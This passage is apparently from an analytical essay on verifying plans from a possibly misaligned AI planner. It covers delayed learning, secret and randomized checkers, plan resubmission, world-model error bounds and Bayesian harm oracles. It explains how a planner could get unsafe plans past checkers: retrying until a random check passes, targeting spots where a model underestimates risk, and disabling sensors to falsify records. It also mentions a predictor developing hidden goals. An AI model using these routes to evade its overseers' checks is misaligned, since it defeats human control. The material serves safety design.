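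Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, deal with such agents by making the designer slow to react. She waits D rounds before using anything she observes. Each round is worth at most 1 to the agent, so everything it could gain by misleading her is worth at most γ^D/(1 − γ) to it now. If D is large enough, the agent has little reason to depart from what is best for it in the current round. To make sure that it never gives up more than ε, she can set

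D = T_γ ln(T_γ/ε), rounded up, where T_γ = 1/(1 − γ).

T_γ measures how far ahead the agent effectively looks. The table shows the delay for ε = 0.01.

| γ | T_γ | Delay in rounds | Delay at one round a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 70 | 10 weeks |
| 0.99 | 100 | 922 | 2.5 years |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 11,513 | 32 years |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 138,156 | 378 years |
| 1 | Infinite | No finite delay is enough | – |

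For strategic classification, Haghtalab and colleagues run D copies of the learning method of Dong and colleagues in turn, so that each copy has time to wait for its results. Leaving out logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't depend on T, the regret is at most proportional to

T_γ^(1/4) × √d × T^(3/4).

If the agent looks ahead over the whole game, T_γ equals T and the regret bound is proportional to T. The bound then guarantees nothing, because even a designer who never learns has regret proportional to T.

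A cleverer method might do better, but patience causes difficulties in at least one similar problem. When a seller is learning how much a returning buyer will pay, the buyer can refuse good offers to bring the price down. Haghtalab and colleagues note earlier results showing that the seller's regret must grow at least in proportion to T_γ, whatever method she uses.

People discount the future partly because they may not be around for it. A borrower who might move to another bank next year gains little from influencing how this one revises its rules. A single planner that handles every task for years doesn't have this reason to discount, and replacing it doesn't create one if the planner wants its successor to succeed. The operator could eliminate the planner's incentive to influence revisions by never revising the checker, but she would then learn nothing from the planner's behaviour.

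### Secret rules

Even if the checker never changes, the planner can learn which plans pass. The operator may want to keep the checker's rule secret, as many lenders do with credit scoring. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when people try to work out a secret rule from decisions about others.

Let f be Jury's rule and g the rule that people believe she uses. They change their features to satisfy g, and f then decides. Write err(f, g) for the share of wrong decisions. The *price of opacity* is

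err(f, g) − err(f, f),

which is the extra error caused by keeping f secret. Jury chooses f as if people knew it, in the hope that a small error in their beliefs will do little harm.

In the pass-mark example, the error can rise sharply when candidates slightly misjudge a secret mark. Suppose Jury secretly sets the mark at 70, which would classify everyone correctly if she published it, and candidates believe it is 69. Qualified candidates below 69 climb to 69 and fail. Those between 69 and 70 think they have already passed, so they stay where they are and fail too. The error rises from zero to 20%. If candidates believe the mark is 71, only the qualified candidates between 50 and 51 give up, and the error is 1%.

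Secrecy can also help. Suppose Jury sets the mark at 50 without accounting for gaming, and candidates believe it is 49. The unqualified ones who try to game it stop one point short, so the error is zero, compared with 20% for a published mark of 50. In these examples, secrecy makes a rule more accurate if the rule doesn't account for gaming, and much less accurate if it does.

Ghalme and colleagues prove a sufficient condition for secrecy to hurt. Let E be the group of people who would get a different decision if Jury published the rule. The price of opacity is positive if E's share of the population is more than twice the published rule's error rate. Secrecy can correct only the decisions that the published rule gets wrong, and there are fewer than half as many of these as there are people in E, so secrecy must spoil more decisions than it corrects.

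In experiments on 20,222 loan records, secrecy raised the error by about 9 percentage points when each applicant had seen few earlier decisions, and still by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096.

Secrecy changes decisions only from acceptance to rejection, because anyone who is accepted while acting on a mistaken belief about the rule could also have been accepted if they had known it. This seems ideal for an operator who cares only about false acceptances, since the worst secrecy could do is reject some safe plans.

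But the proof treats all acceptances alike, although a planner prefers some accepted plans to others. Suppose the checker accepts a safe plan worth 6 to the planner and, by mistake, an unsafe plan worth 5. If the operator publishes the checker, the planner submits the safe plan. If the operator keeps the checker secret and the planner wrongly believes that the safe plan will fail, it may submit the unsafe one, in which case secrecy has caused a false acceptance.

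Suppose the planner wants an unsafe plan and can change it freely. With a published checker, it finds a version that is certain to pass, if one exists. With a secret checker, it submits the version it thinks most likely to pass, which succeeds with some probability q. For a single submission, secrecy therefore reduces the chance that an unsafe plan is accepted from 1 to q when a passing version exists. The planner needs only one unsafe plan that it is fairly confident will pass, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the whole rule, as a fair test of a secret credit score would require.

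### Random rules and noisy features

Even if the planner knows everything about the checker, the operator can leave the verdict partly to chance, as in Perez-Richet and Skreta's random tests. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives a small, simple example of what happens as manipulation gets easier.

Half of the population has feature 2 and is qualified, and the other half has feature 1 and is not. Acceptance is worth 1, and moving from 1 to 2 costs 0.5. If a deterministic rule accepts only people with feature 2, everyone else moves and is accepted too. The rule is then right half the time, and no other deterministic rule does better. If Jury instead always accepts people with feature 2 and accepts people with feature 1 half the time, moving raises an unqualified person's chance of acceptance by 0.5. That gain is worth no more than the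 move costs, so nobody moves. Jury is right about all the qualified people and half of the unqualified people, or 75% of the population.

If moving costs c instead of 0.5, her best rule that keeps everyone in place accepts feature 1 with probability 1 − c. Its accuracy is ½ + c/2, so the benefit of randomness disappears as c approaches zero, as it did in Perez-Richet and Skreta's tests.

Braverman and Garg also count the effort that qualified people waste on manipulation. They prove that, for a broad class of costs, at least one rule with the best balance of accuracy and effort gives nobody a reason to move. Under such a rule, a move never raises the chance of acceptance by more than it costs. If every move is free, every plan must therefore have the same chance of passing.

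One of their examples seems to escape this limit. Two groups can trade places freely, and reaching a third point costs either group 0.9. The rule accepts people at the unqualified group's starting point 10% of the time, at the qualified group's starting point never, and at the third point always. The qualified group moves to the third point and the unqualified group stays, so Jury is right about 97% of the time. But this result depends on people following a rule of thumb, which is to consider every move that beats staying put and choose the one with the highest chance of acceptance. An exact maximiser gets 0.1 from either starting point, whether by moving to the third point or by taking the 10% chance. No rule can reliably tell which group it came from, because its options are the same from both.

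A random rule also requires Jury to commit to it. Once nobody manipulates, Jury can see who is qualified and would do better to ignore her own lottery. Braverman and Garg prove that, under their assumptions, she has this incentive with any random rule that beats every deterministic one. An institution may find the incentive hard to resist, but a fixed checker can run the lottery as designed.

Institutions may find it easier to use less precise information. Braverman and Garg show that a deterministic rule can be more accurate when it sees noisy features, because noise makes each small change less valuable. Suppose each point added to a score reduces a candidate's utility by 0.02, which left Jury with an error of 50% at any fixed mark. If a random amount between −50 and 50 is added to each presented score and Jury passes totals of 50 or more, a candidate who presents a score of s passes with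 probability s/100. An extra point raises this probability by one percentage point, which is worth exactly the 0.02 of utility lost, so nobody gains by raising their score. The error falls to 25%. If raising a score did not reduce utility, every candidate would present 100 and pass for certain, so the noise would not reduce the error.

### Whether to reveal the draw

An operator who picks one of several checkers at random must decide whether to reveal her choice before the planner writes its plan. Ahmadi and colleagues find that a designer should reveal it. In their example with ten outer points, suppose moves are free and people see only each point's chance of acceptance.

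- If the centre's chance is at least half, an unqualified person from any outer point can go there.
- If some outer point's chance is at least half, an unqualified person can start there.
- If every chance is below half, a qualified person at the centre will usually fail.

An opponent who picks the next person can therefore make the designer wrong at least half the time, even though at most one of the ten candidate rules would be wrong in each case. If the designer draws one of the rules at random and reveals it, a qualified person at the centre always finds a way to be accepted. An unqualified person at an outer point is accepted only if the designer drew the rule that accepts that point, which happens 10% of the time.

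This result assumes that the opponent picks the person before the draw. A planner has no fixed starting point and can write its plan after the draw. Suppose the operator draws one of ten checkers at random. Each checker wrongly accepts some unsafe plan that the planner wants, but no such plan gets past more than three of them. If the operator reveals which checker she drew, the planner can submit a plan that gets past it every time. If she keeps the draw hidden, the planner succeeds at most 30% of the time.

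No unsafe plan passes all ten checks, so she can do better still by running them all and accepting only plans that pass every one. This takes ten times as much computation and leads to more false rejections. A hidden draw may be a reasonable way to save computation when a false acceptance would do only limited harm, but it is a poor substitute for the full set of checks when a false acceptance could be catastrophic.

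### Resubmission

The calculations for secret and random checkers have allowed the planner one attempt. If a plan passes with probability q and the attempts are independent, the chance that it passes at least once in n tries is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Chance of passing each time | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
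| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The hidden draw among ten checkers therefore gives little protection against a planner that can try ten times. Adding new noise on each attempt gives no more protection. A candidate who presents a score of 40 in the noisy test has a 40% chance of passing each time, and a 99% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

Retries also undo the deterrent in Braverman and Garg's example. Suppose Jury rejects feature 1 and accepts feature 2 half the time, and moving to feature 2 lowers a person's utility by 0.5, so that moving isn't worthwhile for a single attempt. Someone who moves once and can then try twice passes with probability 75%, which makes moving worthwhile. To deter people who get ten tries, Jury has to lower the chance per try to about 6.7%, which brings the total back to 50%. Qualified people who use all ten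 tries are no worse off than before. But with unlimited tries, any chance above zero eventually becomes a near certainty, so Jury can deter moving only by accepting no one.

The source of the uncertainty determines whether attempts are independent. If the checker makes a new random draw for each submission, the planner can resubmit the same plan until it passes. The operator can prevent this by storing each verdict and repeating it for the same plan, but the planner can then make a trivial change to the plan and submit it as a new one.

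A secret checker without any randomness always gives the same plan the same verdict, so the planner has to try different plans. The outcomes of these attempts may be far from independent. If all its unsafe plans rely on a single flaw that the checker doesn't have, they will all fail, however many it submits. But the planner can also learn about the rule from each rejection, and may then succeed sooner than the formula predicts.

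Limiting the number of attempts works whenever the operator can bound q. If each submission has at most a 0.1% chance of wrongly passing, the union bound puts the chance that at least one of ten wrongly passes at no more than 1%. The 0.1% must allow for what the planner has learned from earlier verdicts. The limit has to cover all the planner's tasks and all its copies, since three tries on each of 1,000 tasks are 3,000 tries. It also has to count resubmissions of safe plans that the checker wrongly rejected, so frequent false rejections use up the allowance quickly.

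## Guarantees that cover every plan

A limit on attempts helps only if the operator can bound the chance that each attempt wrongly passes. She needs no limit if she has a guarantee that covers every plan, because it holds regardless of the planner's goals or how many plans it tries. A sound checker gives such a guarantee, and so does a world model that never underestimates harm by more than a known amount. The operator then doesn't have to know anything about the planner, but she has to know a good deal about how her model can be wrong, and she usually has to reject some safe plans.

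### A model that is almost right everywhere

Suppose a world model takes a situation and an action and gives a probability for every situation that could come next. Its error for that situation and action is the total variation distance between these probabilities and the true ones, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event. If this error is never more than e, the model's estimate of the probability that an H-step plan causes harm is off by at most H × e. For a 1,000-step plan and an e of one in a million, the estimate is off by at most 0.001.

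To see why, we can imagine the model and the real grid running side by side under the same plan. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) states the standard result that if two distributions are a distance e apart, one can draw from both together so that the two draws differ with probability e. So whenever the model and the grid are in the same situation, they move to the same next situation with probability at least 1 − e. By the union bound, the chance that they diverge within H steps is at most He. If they never diverge, the plan causes harm in both or in neither.

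*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) tracks this overlap exactly. At least a fraction 1 − e of it survives each step, so the error after H steps is at most 1 − (1 − e)^H. This hardly differs from H × e when H × e is small. But when e is one in a thousand and H is 1,000, H × e is 1, which guarantees nothing, while the exact limit is 63%. Some models reach this limit. If a model predicts that a grid will stay healthy forever, and the real grid has a chance e of failing for good at each step, the model misses a failure probability of exactly 1 − (1 − e)^H. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements have to come from how the model learns, not from better analysis.

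The bound also covers plans that react to events or make random choices. Even a planner that knows exactly where the model is most wrong can make it underestimate a plan's risk by at most He.

But the condition has to hold everywhere. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the bound that uses an average error, but the average is over the situations and actions that the plan leads to in the model, so an average over past operations can't replace it. A model that leaves out the backup relays may be accurate to one in a million in every situation on record, because the relays were always on. Its e is still large, because e also covers situations in which they are off.

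Testing alone can't show that e is small, because ruling out a one-in-a-million event takes about three million harmless trials, and those would cover only one action in one situation. The operator therefore has to rely on what she knows about the grid's structure. For example, *Exploration and Experimentation* notes that errors at most add up across independent parts. If the model is accurate to one in a billion for each of 1,000 independent components, it is accurate to one in a million for all of them together. But the components have to be independent under every plan, and lines in a grid can fail together, which is partly why grids have backup relays.

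Total variation is also a harsh measure. If the model predicts a load of exactly 80% and the real load is 80.1%, the distance is 1, the largest possible, even though the mistake is harmless. Predicting a range of loads or rounding them helps.

The number of false rejections depends on how much risk the operator can accept. If she accepts a 1% chance of harm and the product He is 0.001, she rejects plans with a predicted risk above 0.9%, which adds few false rejections. If her limit is one in a billion, she has to reject every 1,000-step plan, including those with a predicted risk of zero, unless e is at most 10⁻¹².

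Shorter plans have smaller bounds. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest letting an AI system run for a fixed time and then moving to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. Splitting a 1,000-step plan into ten parts gives each part a bound of 0.0001, but the total is still 0.001. Splitting the plan still helps because each new check can start from the measured state of the grid instead of a predicted one.

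### When a model ranks plans wrongly

A planner with a wrong model can also misjudge which of two plans is better. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies policies, which are rules that give the probability of each action in each situation. A policy's value is its expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. The paper calls two models *exploitable* if, for some pair of policies, each model gives a higher value to a different one. One of the two models can be the real world.

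Its main theorem shows this is almost unavoidable. Suppose the planner can choose from a set that contains some policy and all sufficiently small adjustments to it. Any two models are then exploitable, unless they rank all the policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value.

The proof uses small adjustments to a policy. If an adjustment raises the policy's value under one model and lowers it under the other, then a small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction give two policies that the models rank in opposite orders. No such adjustment exists only if both values rise in exactly the same direction at every policy, and the paper proves that the models then agree on the whole ranking. Restricting the planner to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't prevent such disagreements, because those sets also allow small adjustments.

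The theorem doesn't apply to a finite list, such as the five plans for the power grid. The paper builds on an earlier theory of imperfect reward functions, in which almost every finite list of policies allows some imperfect reward function that never reverses a ranking. The paper shows by example that there is no such general guarantee for world models. The example is reassuring, though, because every possible model ranks its three policies in the same order, so no model could get that order wrong.

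A reversed ranking isn't necessarily dangerous, because a checker compares each plan with a limit, not with other plans. Suppose the operator accepts plans with a predicted risk below 1%, and lower-risk policies are better.

| Model | Predicted risk of plans A and B | True risk of plans A and B | Ranking reversed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcautious | 5% and 4% | 0.1% and 0.2% | Yes | Two false rejections |
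| Nearly right | 0.02% and 0.01% | 0.01% and 0.02% | Yes | Two correct acceptances |
| Overconfident | 0.01% and 0.02% | 10% and 20% | No | Two false acceptances |

The only dangerous model in the table is the one that ranks the plans correctly. So the theorem doesn't show that a sound checker is impossible, and a model that passed the paper's test could still be unsafe. According to the paper, small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter in practice.

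It therefore also defines a weaker notion, in which a reversal counts only if each model prefers its own favourite by more than some amount g. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let h = 1/(1 − γ) measure how far ahead the planner effectively looks, where γ is the discount per step. If e is the model's largest error, no reversal larger than g can occur as long as h is at most

[(1 + g) + √((1 − g)² + 4g/e)]/2.

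The paper calls this the *safe horizon*. It is roughly proportional to √(g/e), so a model has to be 100 times as accurate for the planner to look ten times as far ahead.

| Largest error e | Safe horizon for g = 1 | Safe horizon for g = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 11 steps | 1.6 steps |
| 1 in 10,000 | 101 steps | 10.5 steps |
| 1 in a million | 1,001 steps | 100.5 steps |

The proof uses Lobel and Parr's result that the two models' values for any single policy differ by at most

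B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)e).

If one policy scored more than g higher under one model, and the other policy scored more than g higher under the other model, the models' scores for the two policies would differ by more than 2g in total. That total is at most 2B, so no such reversal can occur when B is at most g.

The bound can't be tightened in general, because some pairs of models reach it, but typical models may have much smaller reversals. In the paper's two small examples, each with a horizon of ten steps, the bound allows reversals of about 8.8 and 8.5, while the largest actual reversals are 0.66 and 4.35. The model with the larger error e has the smaller reversal, so e alone is a poor guide to how misleading a model is.

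The safe horizon is more useful for a planner that means well. Lobel and Parr point out that a planner that finds the best policy according to the model loses at most 2B compared with the best policy in reality. With an error of one in a million and a horizon of 1,001 steps, 2B is two steps' worth of reward. For a checker, the bound He is more direct because it limits the harm from each plan separately.

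### A model that errs only towards caution

An operator who worries only about false acceptances can use a model that overestimates danger. Under Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of guaranteed safe AI, the world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, if feasible, over-approximate those effects conservatively. Such a model can list everything that might happen next without assigning probabilities. If no sequence of listed events leads to harm, the plan is safe in reality, provided that the list always includes what actually happens.

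Dalrymple and colleagues call a simplified model a *sound abstraction* if it meets two conditions. Each real state must have at least one counterpart in the model, and whenever the real system can move to a new state, the model must be able to move from the old state's counterpart to a counterpart of the new one. The model can therefore follow the real system step by step, so if the verifier proves that the model never reaches a counterpart of a harmful state, the real system never reaches a harmful state.

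Suppose a line is safe up to 90% of capacity and now carries 70%. The operator knows only that the load can change by up to 5 percentage points an hour. After four hours the load could be anything from 50% to 90%, so the verifier can prove that a four-hour plan is safe. After five hours it could be 95%, and the proof fails. If the load usually changes by about 1 point an hour, a rise of more than 20 points in five hours may be extremely unlikely, but a model without probabilities can't account for that. The verifier therefore rejects every plan of five hours or more, unless the plan includes a way to bring the load down.

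False rejections are especially common when people are involved. If the model allows factories to respond to payments by using any amount of power up to their full capacity, the checker has to reject the safe plan to pay them for using power at night. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models, and their top option is to use no model and require a specification to hold in every possible world. No fact about the real world could invalidate a proof that met this requirement. But the checker would reject nearly any plan that acts on a power grid, because it would cause harm in some possible world.

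Even a flawless proof applies only to the model, so the verifier can approve a plan that switches off relays the model leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have compromised formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware. They also note that a checker with a perfect theory of physics still couldn't determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

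Monitors and a backup system, as in the self-driving car design, work best against errors that show up before they do damage. The operator would get a warning if line loads drifted outside the predicted range. But switching off the relays might change nothing she can observe until a line fails, and by then it may be too late for the backup system to help.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans only if accurate models of the world are possible. This is a reasonable reply to some critics, who think the world is too complex for any sufficiently accurate model, but it doesn't show that the checker will have such a model. The checker has to be right, or too cautious, about every plan it might receive, while the planner needs to be right only about the plan it chooses.

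They also reply that a model can include uncertainty about itself. If the model is wrong with probability at most e at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for H steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − e)^H. This resembles the bound on total variation, but the condition is easier to meet because the model only has to list the outcome that occurs, not assign it the right probability. The operator still has to know that e is small for every plan.

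### Consulting every plausible theory

The operator may not trust any single model this much. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) assumes that she has many theories of how the world works and doesn't know which is true.

1. She gives each theory a prior weight, with all the weights adding up to 1.
2. After each observation, she multiplies each theory's weight by the probability that the theory gave to that observation. She then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
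3. She sorts the theories from heaviest to lightest. She keeps a theory if it has at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and all heavier theories.
4. She accepts an action only if every theory she has kept gives it an acceptably low probability of harm.

Let p be the prior weight of the true theory. If α is less than δp, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm is at most the highest probability under any theory she has kept, simultaneously for all times and actions.

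The proof shows that the true theory is unlikely ever to lose much weight. Suppose two theories have equal weights. The true one gives some event a probability of 50%, and the false one gives it 90%. If the event happens, the true theory's weight falls to 0.357, and 1 divided by the weight rises from 2 to 2.8. If it doesn't happen, the weight rises to 0.833, and 1 divided by the weight falls to 1.2. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average is still 2.

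In general, 1 divided by the true theory's weight never increases on average. By *Ville's inequality*, such a positive quantity has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value, just as a gambler playing fair games has at most a 1% chance of ever multiplying a stake by 100. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δp. The operator therefore keeps the true theory, and the most pessimistic theory kept gives a probability of harm at least as high as the true probability.

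The argument doesn't depend on the planner's goals or skill, and it doesn't require the observations to be a random sample. Unlike a union bound over plans, it doesn't get weaker as the number of possible plans grows. Its strength depends on how much weight the operator gave the truth at the start.

That weight may be tiny. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a cautious AI system based on such theories, favouring those that fit the data and have short descriptions. A natural choice is to give a theory with an n-bit description a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ. If the true theory takes 20 bits, its prior weight is about one in a million. With a δ of 0.01, α then has to be below about 10⁻⁸, and more than 100 million theories could pass that cutoff at once. Twenty bits is only about two and a half characters of ordinary text. For a theory that takes 1,000 bits, or 125 characters,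 the cutoff has to be about 10⁻³⁰³.

A single theory with one hundred-millionth of the weight can therefore block a plan. Ordinary false theories soon fall below the cutoff. If a theory starts with the same weight as the truth, and each observation is twice as likely under the truth, 27 observations remove it. But suppose a theory matches the truth on everything in the records but adds that the grid will collapse if anyone pays factories to use power at night. If this exception takes 15 more bits to describe, the theory starts with 1/32,768 of the truth's weight, and no record of past operations will change that ratio. Even after all other theories have lost their weight, the cutoff keeps theories whose exceptions take up to 26 extra bits. The operator has to reject the payment plan until she finds evidence about payments, for example from a small trial.

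With a δ of 0.01, the guarantee may also have a 1% chance of failing. If the operator can accept only a one-in-a-billion chance of failure, the cutoff falls to about 10⁻¹⁵ and keeps exceptions of up to 49 extra bits. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems, and note that some simple theories may classify harmless actions as harmful no matter how much data there is.

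### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a game in which an agent chooses among ten actions for up to 25 rounds. Each action has a known list of ten random bits, and the game has a hidden list of ten bits. An action's average reward is the number of positions where both lists have a 1, and each reward also includes random noise. The 1,024 possible hidden lists are the theories, and each has the same prior weight. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the game explodes and the agent dies. The threshold is close to the average reward expected from the best action, so an agent that seeks reward also tends to choose actions that risk an explosion.

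The agent played 10,000 games with each method of blocking dangerous actions. When α was close to zero, the method blocked almost everything, so the agent seldom died but also earned little. When α was close to 1, it blocked very little, and the agent often died. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging the theories' probabilities of harm, sometimes with fewer deaths and sometimes with more.

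The theorem gives no guarantee in this game unless α is below 1/1,024, and 99% confidence requires α below about 1/100,000. The safest settings in the experiment came closest to meeting this requirement, but they made the agent nearly useless. With larger values of α, the method overestimated the risk far more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for actions that weren't very dangerous. It usually underestimated the risk of actions that actually had a 50% chance of causing harm.

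The experiment was also easier than plan checking because the true theory was among the 1,024 candidates, the computer could calculate every weight, and the agent did not look for actions whose risk the method underestimated.

### Deferring to a mentor

Bengio and colleagues suggest reducing overcaution with a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses mentors in a different guarantee, which doesn't require defining harm in advance. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its theories allow for rewards as low as −L. Once the agent has come to expect high rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. Whenever its expected reward falls to −1 or less, a mentor takes over.

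Ebtekar and Cohen prove a guarantee about any kind of event that a program of K bits can recognise. If L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a fixed constant, the agent never causes such an event before a mentor has. So if the mentors never cause a catastrophe, the agent never causes one that a K-bit program can recognise.

Each extra bit in the description doubles the required L, and the bound on how often the agent must hand over control for safety grows in proportion to L. With K = 20, a 20-bit true theory and a planning horizon of 100 steps, the bound is about 1.5 billion handovers, even ignoring the constant C. The agent also avoids good outcomes that no mentor has achieved. The theorem applies only to an agent with this design, and no computer can run the exact version. An operator who receives plans from an unknown planner can't assume it has this design.

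### When the theories or the weights are wrong

The bound of Bengio and colleagues requires the true theory to be among the candidates. To show what can go wrong otherwise, they use a fair coin and two theories, one that it lands heads 90% of the time and the other that it lands heads 10% of the time. Four more heads than tails make the first theory 6,561 times as plausible as the second, and four more tails than heads do the opposite. The weights swing back and forth forever, so the operator is sometimes almost certain of one false theory and sometimes of the other.

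In the power-grid example, the weights might converge and still be misleading. If none of the theories includes the relays, they may all imply that switching the relays off is safe, and then no cutoff is low enough to help. When observations are independent and none of the theories is true, the weight tends to move to the theories that fit the data best. But a theory can fit past operations very well and be badly wrong about the plan the planner chooses.

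The data also have to record harm correctly. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory of when harm occurs with a theory of when harm is recorded. The two make the same predictions as long as the records are right, so accurate data don't favour either. With a small enough α, the operator probably keeps both theories until the first recording error, so she can block the first attempt at tampering with the records if the true theory counts tampering as harm. But if a plan disables a sensor and hides a failure, the false record counts as evidence against the true theory.

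Finally, the operator has to calculate the weights, which she can't do exactly for 100 million theories of a power grid. Bengio and colleagues say that finding the set of theories to keep is much harder than approximating the weights. They expect to train neural networks to make the estimates, and they ask how one could ensure that the agent proposing actions "has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator". The theorem covers every action because the true theory stays in the set, but even then a neural network can underestimate the risk of a particular plan. The operator would therefore need a bound on the network's error for every plan. In the experiments on learned verifiers, search often found the plans or answers where such errors were large.

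In a follow-up paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) address a different danger, that a network learning to estimate these probabilities might itself develop hidden goals. They prove that the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most CR. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with a similar training loss before training begins, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. They argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated underestimates, or very large ones, and that C is small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers.

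The paper explicitly excludes honest mistakes and questions designed to fool the predictor. It measures safety by what the theories predict from the available data, which leaves open whether those theories capture the real hazards. The predictor gives overconfident answers less often as training continues, but the paper accepts that it may still do so on some rare questions. A planner could choose a plan that requires the predictor to answer one of those questions.
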